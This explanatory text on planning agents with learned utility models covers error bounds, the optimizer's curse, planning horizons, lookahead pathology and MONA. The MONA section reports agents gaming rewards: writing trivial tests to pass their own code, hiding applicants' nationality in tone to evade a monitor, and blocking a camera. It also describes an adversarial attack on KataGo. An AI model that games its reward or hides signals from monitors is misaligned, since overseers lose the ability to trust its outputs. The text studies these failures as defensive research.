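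Σ *q*(*s*) *e*(*s*) = Σ [*q*(*s*)/*p*(*s*)] · *p*(*s*) *e*(*s*) ≤ *R* · Σ *p*(*s*) *e*(*s*),

where *R* is the largest value of *q*(*s*)/*p*(*s*) for any state. In words, the average error on planned states is at most the average error on training states, multiplied by the largest ratio of planned to training frequency.

Suppose that the greenhouse's scores are slightly off even within the rated range, and that the agent spends far more time at high temperatures than the ratings did:

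| Temperature | Share of ratings | Share of planned states | Ratio | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 20 °C | 60% | 10% | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 20 to 24 °C | 35% | 40% | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 24 to 26 °C | 5% | 50% | 10 | 0.8 |

The average error over the ratings is 0.17 points and the largest ratio is 10, so the average error on planned states can't exceed 1.7 points. The actual error is 0.49 points. It would reach 1.7 if the model made all its errors in the hottest band, which a builder who knows only the overall average can't rule out.

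If the planner reaches a state that never occurs in the training sample, as the greenhouse agent does at 38 °C, then *p*(*s*) is zero, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound.

Few real systems have states that can be counted this way. A common substitute is to train a classifier to tell training states from planned states, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a state a 90% chance of being a planned one, the ratio there is about 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. The estimate is least reliable where the ratio is largest, because the classifier's data includes few or no training states there.

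### How the ratio grows with the number of steps

Suppose judges rate whole trajectories, and the sampled behaviour matched the planned action with probability 0.5 at each step. One sampled trajectory in 32 then matches a five-step plan, because 0.5⁵ = 1/32. The planner follows its plan every time, so the ratio is 32. The table shows the result for longer plans, given 10,000 labels and an average error of 0.01 points on the training trajectories.

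| Steps | Sampled trajectories that match the plan | Expected matches among 10,000 labels | Largest possible average error, by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 312 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.01 | 10,486 |

The grower's scale runs only from 0 to 10, so the bound gives no assurance at ten steps. At twenty steps, there is about a 1% chance that any of the 10,000 labels belongs to the planned trajectory. The builder would need more than ten million labels to expect ten that do.

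In the worst case, the planner always picks a trajectory that the utility model gets wrong. Suppose the model is exactly right on 1,023 of every 1,024 sampled trajectories and wrong by ten points on the other. Its average error is about 0.01, but its error on the trajectory the planner picks is always ten points. A test on 1,000 freshly sampled trajectories would have a 38% chance of missing the problem.

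These figures depend heavily on the agreement rate of 0.5. If the sampling behaviour had agreed with the planner 90% of the time, the ratio after twenty steps would be only 8.2 and the bound 0.08 points. A small sample from behaviour close to the planner's can therefore be more useful than a huge sample of random actions.

### When the bound is too pessimistic

Many different paths can lead to the same state. Suppose the sampling behaviour heated or vented the greenhouse with equal probability each hour for twenty hours, starting at 14 °C. Any plan with ten hours of heating and ten of venting ends at 24 °C, whatever the order. There are 184,756 such sequences, so 18% of the sampled trajectories end there. If the utility model scores only the last state, the ratio for a plan that ends at 24 °C is 5.7 instead of a million.

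This helps much less with extreme states. Only one of the million sequences heats for all twenty hours, and no other sequence reaches its final temperature, so that plan keeps the full ratio. A planner whose score rises with temperature will pick this plan. A model that scores whole trajectories doesn't benefit from shared end states.

The bound is also too pessimistic when the utility model generalizes well. It doesn't account for nearby states tending to have similar utilities, so a state without labels counts as completely unknown. For example, if the grower did prefer warmer greenhouses all the way to 40 °C, the model's straight line would be correct at 38 °C even without labels there.

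A builder who knows how fast utility can change may therefore be able to set a better limit. The greenhouse model adds 0.25 points per degree. Suppose the grower's rating never changes by more than 0.375 points per degree. The model is correct at 26 °C, so its error can grow by at most 0.625 points per degree above that. The error is then at most 1.25 points at 28 °C and 7.5 points at 38 °C, which is the actual error there. The 0.375 is hard to justify, because the builder can't tell from ratings made below 26 °C how quickly the grower's opinion changes above it, and a temperature that kills the plants could produce a sudden drop.

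### Why search favours overrated plans

Search favours plans that the utility model scores too highly, even when the model is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed this for decisions in general. If people take unbiased estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. An option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too high.

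In their simplest example, quoted on the forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

The effect grows with the number of options. When all the plans are equally good, the planner picks the one with the largest error. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an expected largest error of about 1.5 standard deviations among 10 plans, 2.5 among 100, and 3.2 among 1,000. This error grows slowly and would reach only 6.4 among ten billion plans.

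In *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of how errors pass through selection procedures, Arbuzov (2026) points out that an accurate score puts an option at a disadvantage when the highest score wins. Among ten equally good options, one with a perfectly accurate score wins only if the other nine all score too low, which happens about one time in 500.

Real plans differ in quality, which reduces the problem. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their simulation results, confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. Arbuzov gives a formula for the case in which both quality and errors are normally distributed:

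expected overrating = σ · √(1 − λ) · *m*_N.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors, *m*_N is the expected largest of *N* standard normal draws, and λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. With 100 plans and λ = 0.5, the winning plan's score is too high by 1.8 standard deviations of the error instead of 2.5. The winning plan is also better than the average plan by the same amount, so the search was still worth doing.

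Errors are rarely independent either. The 729 six-hour sequences end at only 25 different temperatures, so a model that scores the final temperature can make at most 25 different errors. If all the plans were equally good, the chosen plan's score would be too high by about 2 standard deviations, compared with a little over 3 for 729 independent errors. An error that raises every plan's score equally doesn't change which plan is chosen, but it makes that plan look better than it is.

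Search does much more damage when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans. The errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 points for the 990 plans that lead to familiar states and 2 points for the ten that lead to unfamiliar states.

The largest error among the familiar plans averages 0.2 × 3.2, or about 0.65 points. Each unfamiliar plan has a 37% chance of an error larger than this, so the chance that none of the ten exceeds it is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%. An unfamiliar plan therefore gets the highest score about 99% of the time, although only 1% of the plans are unfamiliar. Its score is too high by about 3.1 points on average.

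An unfamiliar plan often wins even when it is worse. If the ten unfamiliar plans were each two points worse than the familiar ones, one of them would still come first about 62% of the time. A builder who checked the scores of a few dozen randomly chosen plans would probably see errors of around 0.2 points and conclude that the model was accurate. (Penalties on unfamiliar states can offset the advantage that large errors give.)

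### The planner as adversary and Goodhart's law

Millidge describes the planner as an adversary of the utility model, because it is often easier to find a strange state that the model overrates than to do the task well. He adds that the planner exploits errors in the world model in the same way, even if the utility function is perfect. As the example of the 1,000 plans shows, the planner can do all this just by picking the highest score, without any hostility or knowledge of the model's weaknesses.

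Millidge expects an agent that exploits its utility model's errors to act incoherently, because its plans fit random noise in the model instead of serving a consistent alien goal. This is partly reassuring, since the quality of the utility model would then limit how effectively the agent could pursue anything. His argument seems right for independent errors, where the winning plan changes with each new draw of the errors, but wrong for the greenhouse, where the error always favours more heat.

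The greenhouse is an example of Goodhart's law, best known in the wording "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the extremal form of the law, states where the measure is unusually high may differ from ordinary ones in ways that break the connection between the measure and the goal, as they do in the greenhouse above 26 °C. The optimizer's curse differs because it needs only random error and occurs even when every state is familiar.

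The harm from optimization depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the score as true utility plus an independent error, and ask whether higher scores still go with higher utility among the top-scoring options. When utility and error are both normally distributed, this correlation fades extremely slowly. When true utility has a fixed range and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which produces large values more often, further search eventually becomes useless but not harmful. When very large errors are more common still, as under a power law, the correlation can become negative, in which case searching harder makes the results worse.

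The distribution of the errors makes a very large difference in practice. Suppose score and true utility have a correlation of 0.99 over all options. If the errors are normal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb allows a planner to select roughly the top one in 50 billion before the correlation weakens seriously. If the errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting fewer than the top 14% may be counterproductive. Under the power-law rule, a planner that picks the best of 1,000 plans would need a correlation of 0.9999995.

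They also construct a case in which optimization drives true utility down without limit, because the largest errors occur where true utility is lowest. Utility can't fall without limit on a scale that stops at zero, but it is plausible that the largest errors would still occur in the worst states, since judges have rarely seen those states and the model gets little correction there. A mixture of reliable and unreliable scores, like the one in the 1,000-plan example, also makes very large errors more common than a single normal distribution with the same overall spread would. The average error on a test set gives almost no information about how common these errors are or where they occur.

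### How prediction and scoring errors add up over a plan

The world model's errors also accumulate as plans get longer, and can do so faster than the utility model's. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies world models of networks, such as groups of connected software tools. It also gives a bound for world models in general, which applies when an agent adds up the scores of the states along its plan.

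Suppose that the world model's prediction for one step is never off by more than ε_F, and that the score of a state is never off by more than ε_R. Suppose also that moving the predicted state by one unit changes its score by at most *L*, and that an error made in one step neither grows nor shrinks in later steps. After *k* steps, the predicted state is off by at most *k* · ε_F, and this changes the score by at most *L* · *k* · ε_F. Adding up these amounts from the starting state (*k* = 0) to *k* = *H* − 1 gives

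total error ≤ *L* · ε_F · *H*(*H* − 1)/2 + ε_R · *H*.

The prediction part can grow with the square of the horizon, because each error affects all the later states. The scoring part grows only in proportion to the horizon, because an error in one score doesn't affect the next. For the greenhouse, take a prediction error of 0.1 °C per hour, a score that changes by 0.25 points per degree and a scoring error of 0.1 points:

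| Hours ahead | Most that prediction errors can add | Most that scoring errors can add |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 24 | 6.9 | 2.4 |

The bound requires limits that hold in every state the agent can reach, and distribution shift breaks such limits. At 38 °C the scoring error is 7.5 points instead of 0.1. If ε_R has to cover that state, the scoring part for a six-hour plan rises from 0.6 to 45 points, out of a possible total of 60. Longer plans reach more states, so ε_R tends to rise with the horizon. The formula therefore doesn't show that scoring errors matter less on long plans, even though prediction looks like the greater worry for any plan longer than nine hours. A builder choosing a horizon has to estimate both parts on the states that the planner will visit.

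An error limit that holds everywhere is useful because it still applies to whichever plan the planner chooses. If no plan's total score is off by more than *B*, the planner can at worst overrate a bad plan by *B* and underrate the best plan by *B*, so the plan it chooses is at most 2*B* worse than the best one. A small average error doesn't guarantee this, because the planner can choose a plan whose error is far above average.

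Actual prediction errors can be well below the prediction part of the bound. If the world model damps errors from one step to the next, they level off. If it amplifies them by 10% per step, the predicted state after 24 steps can be off by 88 times the one-step error, compared with 24 times if errors add up without being amplified. In Song and Cai's simulated networks, most models had a lower typical error at 48 steps than at one. One simple type of model got worse, and its errors became extremely large on some networks.

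Small prediction errors don't guarantee good plans either. Maes and colleagues recorded prediction errors for 256 Push-T trajectories in each of four settings. The errors grew as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. A builder who measured only prediction error would have had trouble telling which plans would fail.

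### A planner that drifted away from its data

Maes and colleagues also observed a planner leaving its training data. The planner, TD-MPC2, has an "actor" network that proposes actions, and it scores predicted futures with learned models of reward and value. They trained TD-MPC2 on a fixed set of expert demonstrations of Push-T, so it couldn't learn from trying its own actions. It succeeded in only 12% of trials, while LeWorldModel, trained on the same demonstrations, succeeded in 94%. On a second task, moving a cube, TD-MPC2 succeeded in 4% of trials and the best method in 86%.

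To see what went wrong, Maes and colleagues plotted the internal states the system passed through. The experts' trajectories stayed among the training states, while those produced by TD-MPC2's actor quickly moved away from them. They suspect that the actor proposes unfamiliar actions and that the world model's predictor makes errors on these.

The plot is good evidence of drift, but weaker evidence about which component failed. Among the methods compared on Push-T, only TD-MPC2 relied on learned reward and value, so its scores may also have been wrong in the unfamiliar states. The experiment didn't measure the two errors separately. A programming mistake is an unlikely explanation, because the same code did about as well as an established method on other simulated tasks when it could collect new data as it learned. Those tasks differed from Push-T, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests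 that the method works much better when it can learn from the states its own actions lead to.

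## Deciding how far ahead to plan

However long the planning horizon is, the world continues after the last predicted step. Many planners cover the remainder with a value estimate. They score each predicted state with a learned reward function *r̂*, then add a learned value *V̂* for the state in which the plan ends:

estimated return = *r̂*(*s*₀) + γ*r̂*(*s*₁) + … + γ^(H−1) *r̂*(*s*_(H−1)) + γ^H *V̂*(*s*_H).

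With γ = 0.99, the value estimate has a weight of 0.90 in a 10-step plan and 0.37 in a 100-step plan. A longer horizon therefore makes the agent depend less on the value estimate and more on its predictions and the scores of the states along the way.

### Where the errors balance

Suppose the greenhouse agent adds up hourly scores from 0 to 10 with γ = 0.99, so that a state's value can be anything up to 1,000. The value estimate is never off by more than 100 points, and an hourly score is never off by more than 0.1. The world model's error grows by 0.1 °C per hour, which adds 0.025 points of error for each hour ahead. The largest possible errors in a plan's total are then:

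| Hours ahead | From the value estimate | From predictions | From scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 90.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 92.5 |
| 36 | 69.6 | 12.5 | 3.0 | 85.1 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 65.4 | 6.3 | 108.3 |

The best horizon here is 36 hours. Planning one more hour adds the error in that hour's score and removes a fraction 1 − γ of the error in the value estimate. The amount removed here is 1% of 100 points, or 1 point, so planning another hour helps as long as the error in its score is below 1 point. That error reaches 1 point at hour 36.

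An intermediate horizon is best only when errors grow along the plan. Every extra hour of planning would help if the hourly error stayed at 0.1 points, and none would if it were 2 points from the start. Prediction errors usually grow, and distribution shift makes scoring errors grow too. A plan that reaches 38 °C at hour six has a scoring error of 7.5 points there, so by this rule the agent should plan less than six hours ahead.

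But the rule assumes the value estimate is still within 100 points of the truth wherever the plan stops. The agent may well have learned its value estimate from the same ratings as its hourly scores, in which case both could be wrong at 38 °C. A shorter horizon helps only if its plans end in states where the value estimate is accurate.

The original greenhouse agent scored only the final state and didn't discount that score. The score has a weight of 1 at every horizon, so planning further ahead never makes the agent depend on it less. The agent just scores a different final state, usually a less familiar one. People can also easily mistake a fault in the score for a limit on the horizon, as happened in some navigation experiments called TwoRoom.

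### The best horizon for rewards learned from demonstrations

In 2015 Jiang and colleagues showed that an agent with an inaccurate world model can do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one that matters to its users. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) looks for the same effect when the world model is correct and the reward function is learned. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches an expert and infers a reward function that explains the expert's choices. It has to assume how far ahead the expert was looking, and it then uses that assumed horizon for its own planning.

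Xu and colleagues express the horizon as a discount factor. Write γ₀ for the true discount factor, γ̂ for the one the system uses, *R*_max for the largest possible reward and *N* for the number of states in which the system saw the expert act. |*S*| is the number of states in the environment, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂ for some reward function. (A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.) The theorem limits how much worse the system's policy can be than the expert's. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

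*R*_max · (γ₀ − γ̂) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)] + [2*R*_max / (1 − γ̂)²] · √( log(|*S*||Π| / 2δ) / 2*N* ).

The part before the plus sign is the cost of short-sightedness. It falls to zero when γ̂ equals γ₀.

The rest comes from overfitting, which means fitting the chance features of a small sample. Overfitting grows with γ̂, partly because reward errors add up over more steps and partly because there are more policies to choose between. Xu and colleagues assume that each state has one action with the highest immediate reward. When γ̂ is 0, the agent always takes that action, so only one policy is possible. When γ̂ is close to 1, an environment with 100 states and nine actions can have more than 10⁹¹ policies that might be optimal, and a few demonstrations can't rule out many of them.

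For an example, take γ₀ = 0.99 and *R*_max = 1, and hold the square-root term at 0.01.

| Discount factor used | Cost of short-sightedness | Cost of overfitting | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90 | 2 | 92 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| 0.96 | 75 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The bound is lowest at 0.96, well short of the true 0.99. This example shows only the shape of the trade-off. The expert can collect at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. A bound of 200 is therefore uninformative, and a bound of 88 is only slightly better. The assumed 0.01 is also optimistic. Even with a single possible policy, reaching 0.01 in a 100-state environment with 95% confidence would take about 35,000 demonstrated states.

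The proof also has a gap. The theorem requires an error that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but the appendix derives a bound on the error that grows with the square root of *N*. Xu and colleagues argue that large errors become less likely with more data, which is plausible but isn't what the formula requires.

An intermediate step in the proof is more useful to someone who trains a utility model on ratings. If the learned reward is never off by more than ε, the total loss is at most the loss from short-sightedness plus 2ε ÷ (1 − γ̂). With ε = 0.05, this bound is 91 at a discount factor of 0.90, 82 at 0.95 and 10 at 0.99. So a fixed reward error is no reason to shorten the horizon, which agrees with the greenhouse calculation. The argument for a shorter horizon requires the reward error to grow with the horizon. It does so in Xu and colleagues' setting because a longer horizon makes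 the expert's reward harder to infer, and for a planning agent because longer plans reach less familiar states.

### Experiments with learned rewards

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on four small tasks in which an agent moves around a grid.

| Task | Number of states | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 100 | 1 at each of 4 goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 225 | 1 at each of 6 goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 100 | 3 or 1 at each of 10 objects, depending on its colour |
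| Objectworld-nonlinear | 100 | 1, 0 or −1, depending on the colours of nearby objects |

Every task had nine actions, a 10% chance of a random move and a true discount factor of 0.99. Each task had ten random versions, and the error count was the number of states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's. The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks, whatever the amount of data. With few demonstrations, the error count first fell as the discount factor rose, then increased sharply. A second learning method, which used a fixed number of steps instead of a discount factor, gave similar results, and its best horizon was shorter than the true 20 steps.

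In the experiments, the best discount factor started high, fell, and then rose gently as demonstrations accumulated, whereas the theorem suggests it should rise steadily. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very few demonstrations the policy is inaccurate anyway, and a long horizon at least lets the system guess what the expert would do in neighbouring states. A builder with little data therefore can't assume that the shortest horizon is best.

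Cross-validation gave good results in all four tasks. The system learned from 80% of the demonstrations at several discount factors and kept the discount factor that led to the fewest mistakes on the other 20%. This did almost as well as choosing the discount factor with full knowledge of the expert's action in every state. The method takes little effort and is worth trying, but the held-back demonstrations come from the expert's behaviour, so it can't detect scoring errors in states that only a planner would reach.

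Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022, *Imitating, Fast and Slow*) tested the planning horizon in a system much closer to the planning agents in this field. Their method, IMPLANT, learns a policy, a reward function and a value function from an expert's demonstrations and keeps all three for planning. They tested it on three simulated robots (a hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah"), with only 200 recorded expert actions for each. At each step, the policy proposes several actions. A simulator predicts the results of each over *H* steps, with the policy choosing all the later actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimated return.

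Qi and colleagues compared horizons of 0, 10, 50 and 100 steps with ten proposals each. The intermediate horizons typically gave the best results, and they attribute this to errors in both the learned reward and the learned value. The simulator was exact, so prediction errors can't explain why 100 steps did worse. Another possible explanation is that the ten plans differed only in their first action, so after a hundred steps the accumulated scoring errors may have been larger than the real differences between the plans.

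The main results used planning horizons of 50 steps for the hopper and the walker and 10 for the half-cheetah. The discount factors from training gave the value estimate weights of 0.61, 0.78 and 0.95 respectively, so planning at these horizons still relied heavily on it. Planning raised the half-cheetah's average return from 4,059 to 5,240, compared with the expert's 9,892, and produced smaller gains for the other two.

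In one comparison, Qi and colleagues dropped the learned policy and planned with random actions, using only the learned reward. The hopper's return fell from 3,633 with the full method to 319. Random actions lead to movements quite unlike the expert's, which the learned reward may have misjudged. It's also possible that random search never found a good way to hop. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but either way the policy's proposals mattered much more than the length of the plan.

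### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Researchers first saw evidence in game programs that looking further ahead can hurt performance. A traditional chess program uses minimax search. It examines possible moves and replies to some depth, scores the resulting positions, and works backwards, assuming that each side always chooses its best move. Deeper search generally makes such programs stronger, and it was one of the main reasons for Deep Blue's success.

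In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl found artificial games in which deeper minimax search led to worse decisions, an effect that became known as lookahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews this history.

For example, suppose a player is in a lost position, and the program misjudges any position 10% of the time, independently. If the program scores the position directly, it has a 10% chance of wrongly calling it won. If it looks one move ahead, it calls the position won when any available move appears to win, which exposes it to the optimizer's curse. It is then wrong 19% of the time with two moves and 96% of the time with 30.

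Nau and colleagues compared the competing explanations in 2010 and identified three conditions that favour pathology:

- Each position offers many moves, so there are more chances for an error to be selected.
- Positions close together in the game have unrelated true values, so a good position may have only one good continuation and a single mistake hides it.
- The program's evaluation has few distinct scores. If it can only answer "won" or "lost", one error reverses the answer, whereas on a fine scale a small error may change nothing.

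Chess has many possible moves but mostly doesn't meet the other two conditions. A typical move changes the place of only one piece, so neighbouring positions tend to have similar prospects, and chess programs score positions finely, in hundredths of a pawn. Nau and colleagues still found pathology in some parts of chess and in some versions of the board game Kalah. Other researchers have found it in problems without an opponent, such as path-finding, so it could affect an agent like the one in the greenhouse.

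Modern planners often use Monte Carlo tree search instead of minimax. It repeatedly follows a path into the tree of possible moves, scores one new position at the end, and averages that score into every position along the path. To decide which move to follow, it picks the one with the highest

average score + *c* · √(log *n* / *n*ₐ),

where *n* is the number of visits to the current position, *n*ₐ is the number of times the search has tried move *a*, and *c* is a constant that controls exploration. A high *c* makes the search spend more time on moves that it has rarely tried.

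Nguyen and Ramanujan built artificial games where they could control how many of the wrong moves lose. They proved that in games where every wrong move loses, a search of *N* positions suffers from lookahead pathology if *c* is at least √(*N*³ / (2 log *N*)), even when the program scores every position perfectly.

The constant *c* must be at least 330 for a search of 100 positions and at least 233,000 for 10,000 positions, whereas a common choice is about 1.4. With such a high constant, the search ignores the scores and spreads its visits evenly over the tree, so the averages for good and bad moves become almost identical as the search goes deeper. Suppose each position has two moves, one of which always loses. After the player's move and the opponent's reply, 100% of the resulting positions are won for the player if the move was good, and 50% if it was bad. Two moves later the shares are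 75% and 62.5%, and two moves after that they are 69% and 66%.

The theorem by itself matters little in practice, but Nguyen and Ramanujan also found pathology at much lower settings of *c*. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and searched between 10 and 100,000 positions, using scores that imitated the errors of the chess program Stockfish. When every wrong move lost, more search reduced accuracy at every setting they tried. When 90% of wrong moves lost, the problem appeared mainly in games with many moves and with high exploration, and it almost disappeared when half of them lost.

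They also used Stockfish to analyze positions from real chess. In 40 to 50% of the sampled positions, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed which side was ahead. This makes it less obvious why chess programs benefit from deeper search. It also makes the artificial games more similar to real ones than they look, though nobody has yet shown Monte Carlo search behaving this way in a real application. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting the quality of decisions against the amount of search before relying on a planner. A builder can do this for the planning horizon too, given an independent measure of quality. The utility model's own scores aren't suitable, since they can rise while the decisions get worse.

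### What more search repaired in Go

Go provides an example of a strong search relying on an evaluation with a systematic error. KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network that estimates who will win from a given position.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained an opponent to find KataGo's mistakes. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it plays Go badly by ordinary standards. In the most effective attack, KataGo builds a large ring of stones that its network rates as safe, and the opponent slowly surrounds and captures it. Positions like this are rare in normal play, so KataGo had seen few of them in training.

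The attacker won every game when KataGo played without search. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won most games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

Search helps once the capture is only a few moves away because it can follow the capture through to the end, where the loss of the stones appears on the board. Earlier in the game, almost every position the search reaches still contains the ring, and the network misjudges it in all of them. Averaging over millions of such positions reduces random errors but leaves this shared error unchanged. Adding these positions to the training data doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested several defences, including this one, and found that newly trained attackers could beat all of them.

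A planner with a learned utility model is in a worse position than a Go program, because Go at least has rules that determine who won. If the greenhouse agent looks further ahead from 38 °C, it usually finds more hot states that the same utility model overrates. But looking further ahead can correct a wrong score if the consequences eventually lead to states that the utility model scores correctly. Suppose the grower had rated dead plants as 0, and the world model correctly predicts that a day at 38 °C kills the tomatoes. An agent that scores the end of a 30-hour plan would then reject the heat, but a six-hour plan would end before the plants died.

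### Planning short steps with a far-sighted overseer

A builder who needs long-term results but doesn't trust long plans can separate the search for actions from the judgement of their long-term effects. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a training method that does this, called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). The agent optimizes only its next step, and an overseer estimates how useful that step will be in the long run.

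Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the reward for its current action plus all the rewards that follow. A MONA agent in state *s* chooses the action *a* that maximizes

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval. The agent gets no credit for rewards that it collects later. It therefore has no incentive to prepare a trick now that will earn a falsely high reward ten steps from now, even if the overseer would never detect the trick. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for a simple causal model of the training process. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

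The approval is a person's or another model's estimate of value. The agent uses this estimate only to compare next steps, so it avoids the stepping-stone problem that Marklund and colleagues described.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks in which an agent could get a high reward dishonestly over several steps. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned rewards for correct tests and for passing its own tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then wrote poor programs that passed them. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The experiment was somewhat artificial because the model was already good at such problems, and the researchers had to tell it that it was a bad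 programmer so that training had something to improve.

The loan task showed how an agent can pass information to itself. A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan after reading only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent did about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

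A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text, but the ordinary agent probably hid its signals in tone because the model was reluctant to mention nationality from the start. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded such mentions, and the agent still used tone.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, tested the effect of the horizon directly. An agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole, after which a camera detects the box and ends the episode. The agent can instead block the camera with one box and then push both in. It gains 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step, so blocking the camera earns more reward unless it takes about 100 extra steps. An agent with a one-step horizon and perfect approval pushed in a single box, while an agent with a longer horizon learned to block the camera.

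When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon long enough for the agent to complete the task and short enough that it left the camera alone. In a real application, though, a builder would have to find such a horizon without knowing what the dishonest plan looks like or how many steps it takes.

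Intermediate horizons also lack a general guarantee. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the short-sighted agent happens to choose the better path. Lengthening the horizon usually increases the measured reward, but not every extension does.

### The cost of MONA and the choice of overseer

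MONA limits an agent to plans whose steps look promising to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert observers thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have given it low approval, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. In Go this would be purely a disadvantage, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is unreliable, a surprising plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit an error, and people often can't tell which.

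How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent is optimal if the approval equals the true value of the next state under the best possible policy, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the value under that expert's policy. MONA can therefore exceed human performance in principle by choosing each step well, but it can't discover a strategy whose steps all look useless to the overseer.

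MONA also doesn't prevent dishonesty within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that lists the expected answers to its tests. A builder has to make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be difficult if a single action can have large effects.

The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues based the loan agent's approval on the decisions of a second, fixed model that read the rewritten applications. The agent learned to signal nationality to that model, and the dishonest strategy returned. This result is in some tension with Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, where judges became more accurate after seeing a simulated outcome. Both findings are credible. Showing outcomes helps when the judge lacks information, but it is risky when the agent can influence how the outcome is measured,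 as a capable planner often can.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for AI systems at the time, and recommended better monitoring instead. They wanted to understand the method before more capable systems made it necessary. They considered it most useful where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

Their experiments leave open how well MONA works when the overseer is itself a learned model. In Camera Dropbox, they calculated approval from a policy that already performed the task correctly. Someone building a real agent wouldn't have such a policy and would probably train a model to give approval, which would amount to another utility model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) sets up a comparison of perfect, noisy, deliberately wrong and learned overseers in the same grid, at horizons including one and four steps. The learned overseer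 combines two models, trained on 512 or 2,048 examples, that predict whether an action belongs to the intended behaviour or the dishonest one.

Such an overseer is easier to train in this grid than elsewhere, because the designers know the dishonest plan and can label examples of it. A learned overseer can also encounter distribution shift, even with a one-step horizon. If it learned from the grower's 2,000 ratings, it might approve every three-degree step up to 38 °C.

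## Deciding whether the utility model must grow with the world model

Builders tend to improve the world model first because every hour of greenhouse recordings supplies training data for predictions, while each new rating takes some of the grower's time. They therefore need to know how the agent's decisions will change if its predictions improve but its utility model stays the same.

### Four effects of better predictions

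| Effect | Helps or hurts | In the greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false futures | Helps | The planner no longer picks a plan because the world model wrongly predicts a pleasant 24 °C |
| Imagined states closer to real ones | Helps | The utility model learned from real recordings, and the predicted states now resemble them |
| More kinds of future to judge | Hurts | The new world model predicts mould and condensation, which the grower never rated |
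| A changed representation | Hurts | The number that used to stand for temperature now mixes temperature with humidity |

A better world model can lower or raise the total error in the winning plan's score. Suppose the planner compares 100 equally good plans. Prediction errors change the plans' scores with a standard deviation of 0.6 points and scoring errors with one of 0.2, or 0.63 combined. Because search favours overrated plans, the winner's score is too high by about 2.5 × 0.63, or 1.6 points. Perfect predictions would reduce this to 0.5 points. But suppose the new world model also reveals that ten of the plans end in heavy condensation, where scoring errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. As in the earlier example of 1,000 plans, one of those ten then nearly always wins, with a score that is too high by about 3.1 points.

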